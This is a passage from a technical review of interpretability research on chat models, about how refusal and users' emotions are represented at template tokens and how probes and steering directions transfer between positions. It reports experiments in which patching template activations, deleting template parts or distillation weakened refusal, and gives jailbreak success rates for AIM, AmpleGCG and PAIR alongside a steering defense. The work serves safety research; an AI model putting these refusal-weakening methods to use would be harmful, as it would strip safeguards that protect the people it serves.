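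where aᵢ is the attention weight on token i and vᵢ its value vector. Leong and colleagues replaced the value vectors in one of these sums with those from the matching harmless prompt and left the other sum alone. They did this while the model processed the final token of a harmful prompt, and they never replaced that token's own values, which would have affected the outcome directly.

A compliance probe measured the effect of the swap, so there was no need to generate thousands of replies. The probe direction was the mean last-layer activation at the final prompt token for harmless prompts, minus the same mean for harmful prompts. It classified held-out prompts with an average accuracy of 98.7%. The normalised effect is the change in the probe's score after the swap, divided by the gap between the two original prompts' scores. For example, if a harmful prompt scores −10, its harmless partner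 scores +10, and the swap raises the harmful prompt's score to +6, the normalised effect is 16/20, or 0.8.

They ranked the heads by how much each one mattered when they swapped both regions, then patched more and more heads in that order. Patching a few heads in the template region had a large effect. Patching the same heads in the message had little effect, and in most models a wide gap remained as they patched more.

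The user's words still affect whether the model refuses. The template tokens and their positions are identical in the two prompts, so their value vectors can differ only because attention has already carried information from the message into them. By the time the model processes the final token, it takes the relevant information mostly from these tokens rather than directly from the user's words.

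Since harm and refusal nearly always occur together in these prompts, we can't tell from the probe's accuracy whether its direction represents compliance or the absence of harm. Compliance is more plausible because the direction is at the end of the network, just before the model chooses its first word. In a further check, Leong and colleagues kept the template region's values swapped while the models wrote whole replies. The models complied with many more harmful requests, although the text of the requests had not changed.

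One of these replies shows that the template region carries more information than whether a request is harmful. It began with "A simple math problem!" and then answered the original request, which had nothing to do with mathematics. Leong and colleagues suggest that the opening came from the harmless prompt that supplied the values. This is a single example, but it is consistent with the template region strongly influencing how the reply opens, while later reply tokens can still get the details from the message. If so, the template region holds a partial summary of the turn, perhaps one that favours information useful for producing the first few words.

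The test is somewhat biased toward the template because it always starts from a harmful prompt, and many heads already give the template region more weight on harmful prompts. Swapping values from a harmful prompt into a harmless one, head by head and region by region, would show whether the message matters more when the model is about to comply.

In the reply inversion task, the refusal direction had little effect when Zhao and colleagues applied it only to the request tokens, which supports the same conclusion. They suggest that the model may process refusal only after it has seen certain tokens, especially those in the template region. Alternatively, the refusal direction may mean little at other positions because it comes from the final prompt token.

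### Which layers carry the information

Leong and colleagues also patched whole hidden states from a harmful prompt into the matched harmless prompt, one template position and one layer at a time, and measured how much of the tendency to refuse transferred. The states with large effects lay before the final position, mostly in the middle layers. The researchers describe information about harm passing through these states and becoming a decision at the final prompt token.

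This could explain why Arditi and colleagues found their best refusal directions for Llama 3 at the end-of-turn marker, in the first half of the network's layers. The marker's state in those layers can influence refusal before the final token has collected the information.

Leong and colleagues built a separate harmful-minus-harmless direction for every layer and each of the five template positions in Llama-3-8B. They counted a state as harmful if its score was above the midpoint between the two class averages. Successful jailbreaks lowered the share of harmful states at all five positions. In failed jailbreaks, the share at the last positions, from the role word to the final newline, started low and rose sharply in the middle layers to about the level of ordinary harmful requests. A low score at the final newline in an early layer may therefore only mean that the information hasn't reached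 that position yet.

### Punctuation as a gathering point

Other tokens with little meaning of their own, such as punctuation marks, also seem to store information about the surrounding text. Leong and colleagues cite as evidence a 2023 study by Tigges and colleagues of how language models represent sentiment, and later work by Razzhigaev and colleagues. On this account, chat templates give a model a regular place to store information, as it already does at commas and full stops.

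Leong and colleagues tested this connection on one pair of prompts in Gemma 2 2B. They added a quotation mark after "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", then patched hidden states at that mark and in the template region. Patching at the quotation mark had clear effects in the middle layers, similar to those of patching the template tokens. They conclude that punctuation at the end of a message can act as an extension of the template.

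A single pair of prompts can't establish this in general, but if it holds, it complicates the comparison between the last user token and the template. A question mark at the end of a message may gather information about the whole turn, whereas a final word also has to represent its own meaning, and the model may then gather more of that information at the end-of-turn marker. This could be why the tokens just before the last one failed Zhao and colleagues' clustering test. A researcher could test for the effect by running the same messages with and without their closing punctuation and comparing the readings at the last user token.

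### Deleting the template region

Patching shows that the model uses the template region when it is there. Removing the region tests whether the model also needs it. Zhao and colleagues gave three chat models harmful requests from AdvBench, first in the normal format and then without the template region, so that the reply started right after the last user token. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a typical phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot".

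| Model | Refusals with the template region | Refusals without it | Share that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0% | 85.3% | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.0% | 58.9% | 61% |
| Qwen2-7B | 98.0% | 81.3% | 83% |

Refusal became less frequent in all three models, and Llama 3 lost more than a third of its refusals. But most refusals remained, so the template region can't be the only place where these models can prepare one. Without that region, the models can often still refuse with the last user token serving as the final prompt token.

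It is hard to say how much of the loss comes from missing information, because removing the closing tokens removes both a place to gather information and the signal that the user has finished and the assistant should speak. The resulting prompt is unlike anything the models saw in chat training, where the assistant's words always follow a completed user turn. Without the signal, a model may continue writing the user's message, and the count would treat this as acceptance because it contains no refusal phrase. Some of the replies were real answers, however. The Llama 2 examples that Zhao and colleagues print include a false news story of the kind the user had requested.

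The patching experiment avoids this problem because it keeps every template token in place and swaps only the values in the template region. Llama-3-8B became more compliant in this experiment too, so the missing signal probably doesn't fully explain the drop. Neither experiment shows how much each cause contributes.

### Deleting one part at a time

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, removed different parts of the template from three small chat models. They used harmful requests from HarmBench and had a separate classifier judge the replies, which is a better measure than searching for set phrases. The table shows how often the original models gave a harmful answer.

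| Removed from the prompt | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.2% | 11.6% | 17.7% |
| Markers for the start and end of the text or turn | 16.4% | 15.7% | 32.4% |
| Role tags | 22.3% | 17.8% | 48.8% |
| The whole template | 35.7% | 14.5% | 32.1% |

In all three models, removing the role tags increased harmful answers more than removing the boundary markers did. If the increase came only from having fewer tokens at which to gather information, removing the whole template should have the largest effect. That is true for Llama. But in Qwen, removing only the role tags led to far more harmful answers than removing the whole template, and in Gemma, removing either part alone was worse than removing everything. A broken template may disrupt these models more than plain text, which is familiar from their original training. This supports the objection that deletion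 tests partly measure how unusual the prompt is.

These deletions also affect the text before the user's message, including the word "user", so they don't isolate the template region. The role tags and boundary markers differ in number as well as function.

Gemma 2 2B uses the template without depending on it much. It is one of the six models in which Leong and colleagues found that the final token draws mainly on the template region, and Minder and colleagues found much of the effect of chat training at its template tokens. Yet removing the entire template raised its rate of harmful answers by only about three percentage points. The model apparently has another mechanism for refusal that works well enough without the template.

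Budathoki and colleagues mainly studied distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Training their small models on harmless instructions weakened refusal, particularly when the training examples used the chat template. When they removed parts of the template from the distilled models, no single part consistently accounted for the weaker refusal. This result concerns the safety lost in distillation, so it doesn't show that all template tokens contribute equally to refusal.

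The distillation results provide some evidence about dependence. The table shows the share of Sorry-Bench requests that the Gemma model answered harmfully before and after distillation.

| Gemma-2-2B | Tested with the chat template | Tested as plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 16.0% | 19.9% |
| After distillation in plain text | 19.2% | 41.0% |
| After distillation with the chat template | 51.4% | 71.5% |

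Training in plain text doubled the rate of harmful answers to plain-text prompts but hardly changed the rate for prompts in the chat template. The Llama and Qwen models showed the same contrast. This suggests that refusal with the template and refusal without it rely on partly different computations. The computations can't be fully separate, because training with the chat template damaged refusal in both cases.

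Researchers extracting activations should keep the model's chat template intact, even when they read the last user token. Dropping the template region leaves the hidden states up to that token unchanged, but it changes the reply. A researcher who labels prompts by whether the model refused would then have labels that reflect behaviour the model doesn't normally show.

### End-of-turn marker, role word and final newline

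A researcher who reads a single template token has to choose which one. The table collects the evidence for the three main candidates in the Llama 3 layout. The evidence comes from different models and tests, so it can't be used to rank the candidates.

| Token | Evidence that it carries information | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| End-of-turn marker | source of the best refusal directions for Llama 3 in the search by Arditi and colleagues | removing boundary markers did less damage than removing role tags |
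| Role word | target of attention in one Llama 3 head on harmful prompts; removing role tags did more damage | the attention example is a single head, and the removal also affected the user's header |
| Final newline | directly determines the first word of the reply | a low harm reading in early layers may only mean that the information hasn't arrived |

The evidence on the marker and the role word is compatible. The marker comes first and the role word can attend to it, so an intervention at the marker may work partly through the role word. The role tags also indicate whose turn it is, which matters for refusal whether or not the role word stores anything about the message. Unlike deletion, patching can distinguish between these functions because it leaves the role word in place and changes only its hidden state.

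The model predicts the first word of the reply at the final newline, so a patch there in a late layer may change little more than the choice of that word. The other template tokens affect the first word only through later tokens, so a successful patch at one of them is evidence that information passed along the sequence.

In a middle layer, the end-of-turn marker or the role word is therefore a reasonable place to look for information that the model has gathered and will use. In later layers, the final newline becomes a better choice, especially for predicting the reply. For refusal, both interventions and probes support this advice. For emotional tone, it is mostly extrapolation, since Wang and colleagues show that a fixed token can hold an instructed emotion, but not that the model passes a user's mood through the template in the same way. A fair test would pair calm and irritated messages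 that make the same request at the same length, then swap the states at each template token in turn to see which swaps change the model's response.

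## Does a tone probe read the user's tone or the tone of the coming reply?

When a user writes "Everything is just terrible right now", Claude answers gently, and Sofroniew and colleagues found their "loving" vector active both before and during the reply. Suppose a researcher trains a probe at the final prompt token to tell sad users from cheerful ones. The probe may score well, but it could be detecting either the sadness of the message or the gentleness of the coming reply. The two usually occur together, as harm and refusal do. Separating them requires conversations in which the reply should not sound like the user.

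The main evidence comes from the same study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. It measures how strongly a hidden state points along an emotion vector, which the researchers built by averaging over stories about characters. The prompts label the speakers "Human" and "Assistant", so the final prompt token is the colon after "Assistant".

### Eight prompts where the tones should differ

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts for which they expected the reply's tone to differ from the user's. Each is a short statement followed by "What do you think?" The table describes five of them.

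| The user's statement | Tone of the statement | Start of Claude's reply |
|---|---|---|
| The boss fired them after fifteen years, without warning | upset | sympathetic, then practical |
| Claude's last response was useless | annoyed | accepts the criticism |
| They put all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency | untroubled | concerned |
| They have had chest pains for weeks but are sure it's nothing | unworried | blunt and serious |
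| Honey never spoils, even after 3,000 years in a tomb | delighted | shares the delight |

They read the emotion vectors at the period that ends the statement and again at the colon. They also let the model write 20 tokens of its reply and averaged the readings over those tokens.

| Readings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Period and colon | 0.11 |
| Period and reply | 0.59 |
| Colon and reply | 0.87 |

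The reading at the colon therefore predicts the reply's tone better than the reading at the period does. It accounts for about 76% of the variance in the reply's readings, compared with about 35% for the period. The weak correlation between the period and colon readings suggests that the vectors measure something different at each token. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the model has prepared the emotional content of its reply by the time it reaches the colon.

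If all three correlations came from the same readings, the 0.11 and 0.87 would limit the third to 0.59, which is exactly the reported value. The readings at the period and the colon would then together have to predict the reply's readings almost perfectly, which is rare in real data. The 0.11 probably comes from a different selection of vectors or prompts than the other two, so it is safer to treat it as a sign of a weak relationship than as a precise estimate.

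The "loving" vector rose substantially at the colon in all eight prompts. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret this as the model preparing a caring reply whatever the user expresses. But a rise shared by all the prompts does little to distinguish them, and it may inflate the 0.87 correlation. If tokens in the assistant's turn generally have high "loving" and low "hostile" readings, the colon in the honey prompt would also correlate with the reply about chest pains. Subtracting each vector's average over the eight prompts, separately at each position, would show how much of the correlation depends on the individual message.

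### The period is not the last user token

The user-side reading comes from the period after the statement, but all eight prompts continue with "What do you think?" The last user token is the question mark, at least five tokens later. So the test doesn't compare the last user token with the final prompt token, although the study in places describes the period as the end of the user's message.

This matters because, under causal attention, the activation at the period can't depend on the question that follows. At that point, the user could still either ask for an opinion or go on with the story. The activation at the question mark can draw on the entire message and may already reflect the coming reply. The change in tone between the period and the colon could happen at the question mark, in the template region, or gradually across both.

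Another of the study's examples suggests that the reply's tone can begin to show before the user's message ends. A user asks how to get back into running after years away. The "happy" vector is moderately active over the message, rises at the final question mark, and stays high at the colon before the reply and in the cheerful reply itself. The question mark is no happier than the words before it, so the last user token may already reflect some of the reply's tone. This is only one conversation, and the activation at the question mark might also reflect the pleasant tone of the whole message. But when a user's mood shows in one sentence, a reading at the end of that sentence is less likely to pick up the reply's tone than one at the end of the message.

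### The same message before and after assistant training

A better way to isolate the reply is to keep the user's message fixed and change the model that answers it. Sofroniew and colleagues did this by comparing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its base version, using the same vectors for both and reading them at the colon.

The base and trained models' readings correlated at 0.83 for neutral questions and at 0.67 for emotionally difficult ones. Assistant training lowered the readings for outgoing emotions such as "playful" and "enthusiastic" and raised those for subdued ones such as "brooding" and "reflective". In one prompt, the user tells the model that it is basically perfect. The base model replied that it was flattered, while the trained model said that such praise made it a bit uncomfortable. At the colon, the readings for "happy", "excited" and "jubilant" were lower in the trained model than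 in the base model.

The user's praise was equally warm in both cases, so a reading that reflected only the user's words should have changed little. The difference between the models also grew in later layers, which fits the idea that those layers prepare the reply. But training could also have changed how the model interprets a flattering user. Comparing the two models' readings at the user's own words would help rule this out, because those readings should stay mostly the same if only the reply changed.

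### Changing one word of the message

The period and the colon are different tokens, so their readings are hard to compare. Sofroniew and colleagues avoided this problem by using pairs of prompts that differ in only one place, which let them compare each token with its counterpart in the other prompt.

In one pair, a user who has been married for ten years says things have been really "hard" or really "good" lately. Both versions then describe the same anniversary party and ask what to do. In another pair, a user who feels great has just taken 1000 or 8000 mg of Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous at the higher dose, and asks for help getting more. Another set contrasts users who say they feel an emotion with users who say they don't.

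| Pair | At the word that differs | Later in the user's text | At the colon |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" or "hard" marriage, "happy" vector | early layers differ most | early layers barely differ; late layers keep a difference, largest at "throwing" | large difference |
| 8000 or 1000 mg, "terrified" vector | no clear difference in early layers | difference grows in late layers | sharp peak in late layers |
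| Feeling or not feeling an emotion, vector for that emotion | early layers respond either way; late layers fall to near zero after "not" | early layers already differ at "now", the end of the statement | only later layers differ |

Early layers mostly respond to the current word. They represent "hard" as less happy than "good", but they don't represent 8000 mg as frightening, because that depends on what the number refers to. Late layers also reflect the context, even at the identical words about the party. A reading from an early layer at the colon can therefore miss a difference that is clear in late layers.

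The marriage pair doesn't show whose tone the probe reads at the colon. A user who says that things have been hard sounds less happy, and a sensible reply is less cheerful too, so the "happy" reading should fall either way. The Tylenol pair is more useful because the user expresses the same delight at both doses. If the probe were reading the user's expressed tone, its output should hardly change with the dose, but the "terrified" reading at the colon rises with the dose.

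That reading also rises on the user's words after the dose, although the user isn't afraid. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret this as the model's assessment of the situation. A vector read on the user's text can therefore respond to something other than the user's tone, such as danger the user hasn't noticed. The model may also start preparing a worried reply while it is still processing the message.

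*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) raises the more general objection that vectors built from stories can't distinguish an emotion from the situations that usually go with it. A story about fear nearly always contains a threat, so the "afraid" vector could represent either the fear or the threat. This matters for a study of tone when users react unusually. If a user jokes about an eviction, vectors that represent situations would reflect the eviction but not the joking.

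### Whose emotion a vector reads

The emotion in a message may also belong to someone outside the conversation. Sofroniew and colleagues used 16 prompts that described two people with different emotions, then mentioned both again. When a word such as "her" referred to the person described as calm, the reading for "calm" was low in the early layers and rose in the later ones, while the reading for the other person's emotion stayed low.

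The choice of token can thus determine whose feelings a probe detects. Suppose a user writes, "My sister is furious, but I'm fine. What should I say to her?" If these results carry over, the model may represent the sister's anger again at "her", just before the question mark. A probe at the end of the message could then label a calm user as angry.

To separate the two speakers, Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, with an emotion chosen at random for each. An excited human might talk to a melancholy assistant. This removes the usual link between the user's tone and the reply's tone, because each human emotion occurs with many different assistant emotions. They then built separate vectors for each combination of speaker and turn:

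| Hidden states from | Vector for the human's emotion | Vector for the assistant's emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Human's turn | present speaker | other speaker |
| Assistant's turn | other speaker | present speaker |

For each emotion, the two present-speaker vectors were very similar, as were the two other-speaker vectors, but the present-speaker vectors were nearly orthogonal to the other-speaker vectors. For example, the vector for the human's sadness during the human's turn closely resembles the one for the assistant's sadness during the assistant's turn, but not the one for the human's sadness during the assistant's turn. The split was the same when the researchers replaced the two names with "Person 1" and "Person 2", so it depends on whose turn it is, not on the roles of user and assistant.

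The story vectors resembled the present-speaker vectors more than the other-speaker ones, so they mainly reflect the user's tone on the user's words and the assistant's tone in the assistant's turn. In an exchange with a very excited user, for example, the "calm" vector was essentially inactive on the user's message but active on the calm reply, including the colon before it. If the colon counts as part of the assistant's turn, as these readings suggest, a low "sad" reading there doesn't mean that the model no longer represents the user's sadness. The model may represent it along the other-speaker vector, where a story vector would almost entirely miss it.

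The correlation of 0.11 is therefore evidence that story vectors give different readings before and after the change of speaker, but not that the hidden state at the colon lacks information about the user.

The user's tone can be read in two ways. Vectors extracted from stories or from the speaker's own turns work on the user's words. Reading the user's tone at the colon or in the reply requires vectors trained on the assistant's turns, labeled with the user's emotion. The second method isolates the user's tone less well because the other-speaker vectors seem to partly encode how the present speaker might react. A vector for the user's anger, read during the assistant's turn, may therefore also respond to an apology.

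Averaging a story vector's scores over a whole conversation mixes the user's tone with the assistant's, so a furious user and a patient assistant could produce an unremarkable mean. Taking a separate mean for each speaker's turns avoids this.

The dialogues don't show where in the template region the change of speaker takes effect. A researcher could find out by reading each template token separately in dialogues where the two speakers' emotions are independent.

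### The search for a lasting emotional state

All these readings depend on the current phrase or the one about to follow. Sofroniew and colleagues call them local and give the example of Claude writing a story, where the vectors follow the character for a while and may return to Claude's own tone at the end. The researchers wondered whether the model also keeps a more permanent record of a speaker's emotion that a probe could read at any token, even when the speaker talks about something else.

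They built a new dataset for this search. In each dialogue, a preamble describes a character's emotional state, but the character doesn't always express it. They combined all the dialogues, took hidden states from that character's turns and trained a logistic regression probe to choose among 15 emotions. They tested this mixed probe on a held-out tenth of the data, where random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

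| What the character does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides the emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story | 76.0% |
| Discusses other people | 82.6% |

The probe was well above chance in every condition, but it was more accurate when the character hid the emotion than when the character expressed it. This is suspicious, because an openly angry character should be the easiest to classify. The generated dialogues may contain other clues. A model instructed to write a character who hides anger may produce typical signs of hidden anger, and if the preamble stayed in the context, attention could copy the emotion from there.

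The probe then failed on natural documents. The researchers searched a large collection for the passages with the highest readings but found little recognizable emotion in them, and the readings were very low overall. They concluded that the probe had probably learned peculiarities of its training data.

The failure doesn't prove that the model lacks a lasting record. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that any such record may be nonlinear or exist only in the keys and values that attention computes from earlier tokens. In the second case, the model could retrieve the user's earlier anger when it becomes relevant, without keeping it in every hidden state. A probe at an arbitrary token would find nothing until the model had retrieved it.

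During this search, they also found a representation of what they call deflected emotion, as when a character stays outwardly calm in circumstances that would normally provoke anger. Such a direction might help detect annoyance in polite users, whose words barely activate an ordinary anger vector.

### How long the user's emotion stays readable

*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (Zhang and Zhong, 2025) gives a more optimistic picture of persistence, using probes trained directly on the user's emotion. Zhang and Zhong collected about 400,000 short texts in the style of Reddit comments, which a Qwen model sorted into anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutral. They trained small nonlinear probes on several open Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, always reading the last token of the input.

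When the input was the text alone, this was the last user token. With the chat template added, it was the final prompt token or, in some models, a marker for the reasoning block. The table shows last-layer accuracy for two of the models, and how often the reply itself expressed the user's emotion, as judged by the same Qwen model and averaged over the seven categories. Guessing among the seven categories would give about 14%.

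| Model | Probe, text alone | Probe, with template | Reply expresses the user's emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.1% | 78.7% | 44% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 71.5% | 76.7% | 38% |

The template raised accuracy in all seven chat models, by 1.3 to 5.2 percentage points. The final prompt token therefore contains plenty of information about the user's emotion. But the comparison doesn't show that it is a better place to read than the last user token of a normal prompt, because the text-only version also lacked the template before the message. The comparison also covers only the last layer, whereas accuracy with the template peaked halfway through Llama-3.2-3B and three quarters of the way through Qwen3-4B.

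Angry messages got an angry reply only 18% of the time from Qwen3-4B and 16% from Llama-3.2-3B (last column). If the probe could detect only which of the seven emotions the reply would express, it would have done much worse. But replies to angry users may share an apologetic tone that the seven categories don't capture, and a probe trained on the user's emotion could learn to treat a coming apology as a sign of an angry user. The final prompt token therefore probably holds information about the user as well as the reply, but these results don't fully separate the two.

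The labels are also noisy. Zhang and Zhong's printed examples of sadness include the message "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!" Some of the models they tested are closely related to the one that labelled the data, which could make it easier for the probes to reproduce that model's labelling mistakes.

Zhang and Zhong then tested how long the emotion remains readable. They had the models write replies of up to 512 tokens and trained a probe to recover the user's emotion from a single hidden state anywhere in the reply. The probe also received the token's position, so it could learn to treat early and late tokens differently. The user's emotion remained detectable for hundreds of tokens. Anger and fear lasted longest, while joy and surprise faded much faster. Disgust faded sooner than anger, although the models represent the two similarly.

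The probes may be reading the reply itself, which would explain the apparent conflict with the failed search in Claude. If the model writes 300 tokens to calm an angry user, each of those tokens carries some information about the original message. Zhang and Zhong similarly attribute the persistence of anger and fear to the calming or sympathetic tone that assistants keep up after a negative message. Joy may fade because a reply to good news can acknowledge it in one sentence and move on.

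To distinguish a stored emotion from one that the model keeps re-expressing, a researcher could put the same reply after a neutral message and run the probe again. If the probe still detects anger, it is reading the words of the reply. If it no longer does, the hidden states must have been drawing on the original message.

A long transcript from a later model shows how a tone can last without a permanent state behind it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes a task in which the model's command tool returned no output across 847 attempts. The "frustrated" reading peaked early, as the first dozen commands failed. The "desperate" reading rose gradually, and "sorry" rose near the end, as the model drafted its apology. These readings are averages over a moving window of 2,000 tokens, so they show trends in what the model was writing, not whether the emotion was present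 at every token. The model also wrote comments such as "This is getting desperate", which gave the vector new text to activate on.

### How far the Claude results extend

The contrast between the period and the colon comes from eight prompts in one model. That model is closed, so outside researchers can't repeat the test on it. The emotion vectors have replicated fairly well in other models. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) built them for two small open models, Apertus-8B-Instruct and Gemma-4-E4B. The vectors' main direction of variation correlated with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is at 0.76 and 0.83, compared with 0.81 for Claude.

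*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the procedure on the base version of Gemma 2 27B and got 0.72. The study couldn't test the change at the colon because a base model has no assistant turn. At least 52% of the vectors had their highest reading on a token that couldn't express an emotion concept by itself. Even in documents that contained the word for the emotion, the highest reading fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. A peak at a token is therefore poor evidence that the emotion is expressed there.

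The closest match to the readings before a reply is Hong's (2026) *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, a blog post about Llama 3.1 8B. Hong read the last token of 12 prompts that Sofroniew and colleagues wrote to imply an emotion without naming it, such as one about a dog that died that morning. For nine of the prompts, the intended emotion had the highest reading among 12 vectors. When Hong varied numbers such as the dose of Tylenol, the readings moved in the expected direction in 19 of 24 combinations of prompt and emotion. These tests show that a single late token responds to implied emotion in an open model, but they can't show whose emotion it is because the user's tone and the tone of a fitting reply mostly match.

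Vectors built from the stories may also respond partly to vocabulary. Claude was told not to use the emotion word or its synonyms, but a story about grief still contains words such as "funeral". *World Properties without World Models* (2026) averaged static word vectors, which don't change with context, over stories made in the same way. This much simpler method could still tell each emotion from 11 others with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. The Tylenol pair is somewhat reassuring because its two versions differ by a single digit and have the same emotional vocabulary.

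The correlation of 0.87 has a related weakness, because Sofroniew and colleagues measured the reply's tone with the same vectors they had used at the colon. If a vector responds to something other than its emotion, it will probably do so in both places, and the error will look like a successful prediction. Human ratings of the replies would be a more independent check.

Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview includes a similar comparison, with a language model as the judge. According to *Emotion Probes*, an online summary of the system card, the assessment took readings at the last token before the response for 450 questions about the model's own circumstances. *Section 5*, another page of the summary, reports that the correlation between these readings and the judge's scores for expressed emotion was as low as 0.18. Rewording the questions more positively halved the average sadness reading,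 from 0.014 to 0.007, but the change didn't persist into the response. The 0.87 in the earlier study covers only the first 20 tokens of each reply, which is often just long enough to acknowledge how the user feels.

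## Does a direction found at one position work at another?

A company might train a probe for irritation on the last token of each user message, then run it on every token of a conversation, including the replies. Steering often extends a direction to new tokens too. Arditi and colleagues took their refusal direction from one token in the template region and added it at every token. Both uses assume that the direction represents the same thing at tokens that weren't used to find it. The emotion vectors for Claude show that this assumption can fail, since the vectors for the user's emotion in the user's turn were nearly orthogonal to those in the assistant's turn.

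### Estimating, scoring and applying

A researcher chooses which tokens to use when estimating a direction from hidden states, when scoring new text with it and, if steering, when applying it. These three sets of tokens can differ, but papers often describe a direction by only one of them.

| Direction | Estimated from | Scored at | Applied at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, Arditi and colleagues | one template position | – | every token |
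| Harmfulness, Zhao and colleagues | last user token | last user token | tokens before the question about harm |
| Refusal, Zhao and colleagues | final prompt token | final prompt token | every prompt token |
| Harmfulness, Leong and colleagues | each template position | template region and reply | reply |
| Refusal, Yin and colleagues | final token of each sequence | every token of prompt and reasoning | – |

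To show that a direction transfers between positions, a test must keep the direction fixed and change the token. Miao and colleagues trained a new probe at each position, so their comparison doesn't test transfer. The probes' high scores show that both positions hold the information, but a probe trained at one might still not work at the other.

Some researchers avoid transferring a direction from prompt to reply by estimating it on the reply itself. For example, *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) builds directions for 53 personality traits by averaging hidden states over reply tokens, then subtracting the average for replies without the trait from the average for replies with it. A position chosen for one model may also be wrong for another. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) notes that the number of template tokens varies between models, which can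 change the best place to extract a steering vector.

### A shift that breaks the threshold but not the direction

Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers. At the final prompt token, harmless prompts average (1, 1) and harmful ones average (3, 2). The difference-in-means direction is r = (2, 1), and the dot product with r gives an average score of 3 for harmless prompts and 8 for harmful ones. The midpoint, 5.5, is a natural threshold. The table shows the results of applying the same r and threshold to reply tokens under three different assumptions.

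| Tokens | Harmless average | Harmful average | Scores | Result with threshold 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final prompt token | (1, 1) | (3, 2) | 3 and 8 | correct |
| Reply, all states shifted by (1, 2) | (2, 3) | (4, 4) | 7 and 12 | flags both |
| Reply, all states shifted by (1, −2) | (2, −1) | (4, 0) | 3 and 8 | correct |
| Reply, harm lies in another direction | (2, 3) | (1, 5) | 7 and 7 | flags both |

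In the second row, every reply state has moved by the same amount, perhaps because reply tokens differ from template tokens in ways unrelated to harm. The probe now flags everything, but r still separates the classes, so a threshold of 9.5 would fix the problem. The shift in the third row is just as large but perpendicular to r, so it doesn't change the scores. In the last row, the difference between the classes is perpendicular to r, so no threshold can separate them.

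A researcher can't use accuracy at the old threshold to tell the second row from the last one. AUROC works if it is computed from reply tokens alone, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change their order. The constant does affect the order when the researcher mixes prompt and reply tokens. For instance, the highest score in a conversation will tend to come from the reply because scores are higher there.

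Ordinary steering has no threshold, so the shift doesn't affect it. In the second row, adding r to the average harmless state gives (4, 4), which is the harmful average. In the last row, adding r gives a state that matches neither class. But some methods steer only the tokens on the wrong side of a boundary. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes one that raises a token's projection to a target value only if the projection is below the boundary. With a boundary of 5.5, this method would leave the harmless reply state in the second row unchanged, because its score of 7 is already above 5.5. A few labelled replies would be enough to set a better boundary.

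### Harm probes from the template on reply tokens

Leong and colleagues tested whether directions found in the template region also work in the reply. They used the harmful-minus-harmless direction from each template position and layer of Llama-3-8B to classify the first 50 tokens of new replies. The harmful replies came from successful jailbreaks, and the harmless ones answered harmless requests.

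Directions taken from the final newline at the middle layers, around layer 14, classified the replies with relatively high accuracy, which stayed steady over the 50 positions. Leong and colleagues report a similar pattern for the other four template positions. When they searched all layers and positions for the most accurate direction, they chose one from the final newline in both Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

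They also changed the threshold, which they had set for prompts midway between the average scores of harmful and harmless prompts. To steer replies, they recalculated it from the average scores of harmful and harmless replies. They don't say which threshold they used in the accuracy test. If they used the one from prompts, both the direction and its threshold transferred, which would be a stronger result.

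However, the direction may not detect whether the reply itself is harmful. Leong and colleagues describe the harmfulness signal as staying high during generation when a jailbreak fails and low when it succeeds. A failed jailbreak ends in a refusal, which is a harmless reply, so the direction may score refusals higher than harmful answers. The accuracy test couldn't reveal this because its harmless replies all followed harmless requests. The score may also partly reflect the harmful request, since reply tokens can attend to the prompt. Adding refusals of harmful requests to the test's harmless replies would help to distinguish the effect of the request from that of the reply.

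The direction worked well for steering. During generation, Leong and colleagues added it to any reply token whose score was above the threshold to trigger a refusal. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench under three jailbreak methods.

| Model | Jailbreak | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | AIM, a fixed role-play prompt | 89.3% | 0.0% |
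| Gemma-2-9B | AmpleGCG, a generated suffix | 62.3% | 5.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | PAIR, a prompt refined by another model | 94.3% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | AIM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | AmpleGCG | 29.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | PAIR | 56.6% | 16.2% |

A direction from the template region can therefore change behaviour when applied only in the reply. The comparison covers only attacks, so it doesn't measure how often the method would interrupt a harmless answer. Flagging a refusal by mistake would do little damage here, since the correction pushes the model toward refusing anyway, but it would matter more to a researcher counting harmful replies.

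### When a score changes along the sequence

A probe's score can change from one token to the next because the property it measures has changed or because the average hidden state has shifted. Yin and colleagues trained a refusal probe on final tokens and then ran it over the whole sequence, so either could explain the sudden drop in refusal scores they found at the end of the reasoning.

They report that the drop occurs with harmful prompts but not with harmless ones, although both end with the same closing template. If the template caused a fixed shift, both scores should fall. But their refusal score is a probability, so a harmless prompt that already scores close to 0 has almost no room to fall. Comparing the raw scores, before σ is applied, would be a better check. Harmful replies also became rarer when they switched off the attention heads behind the drop, which is still better evidence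 that the drop is real.

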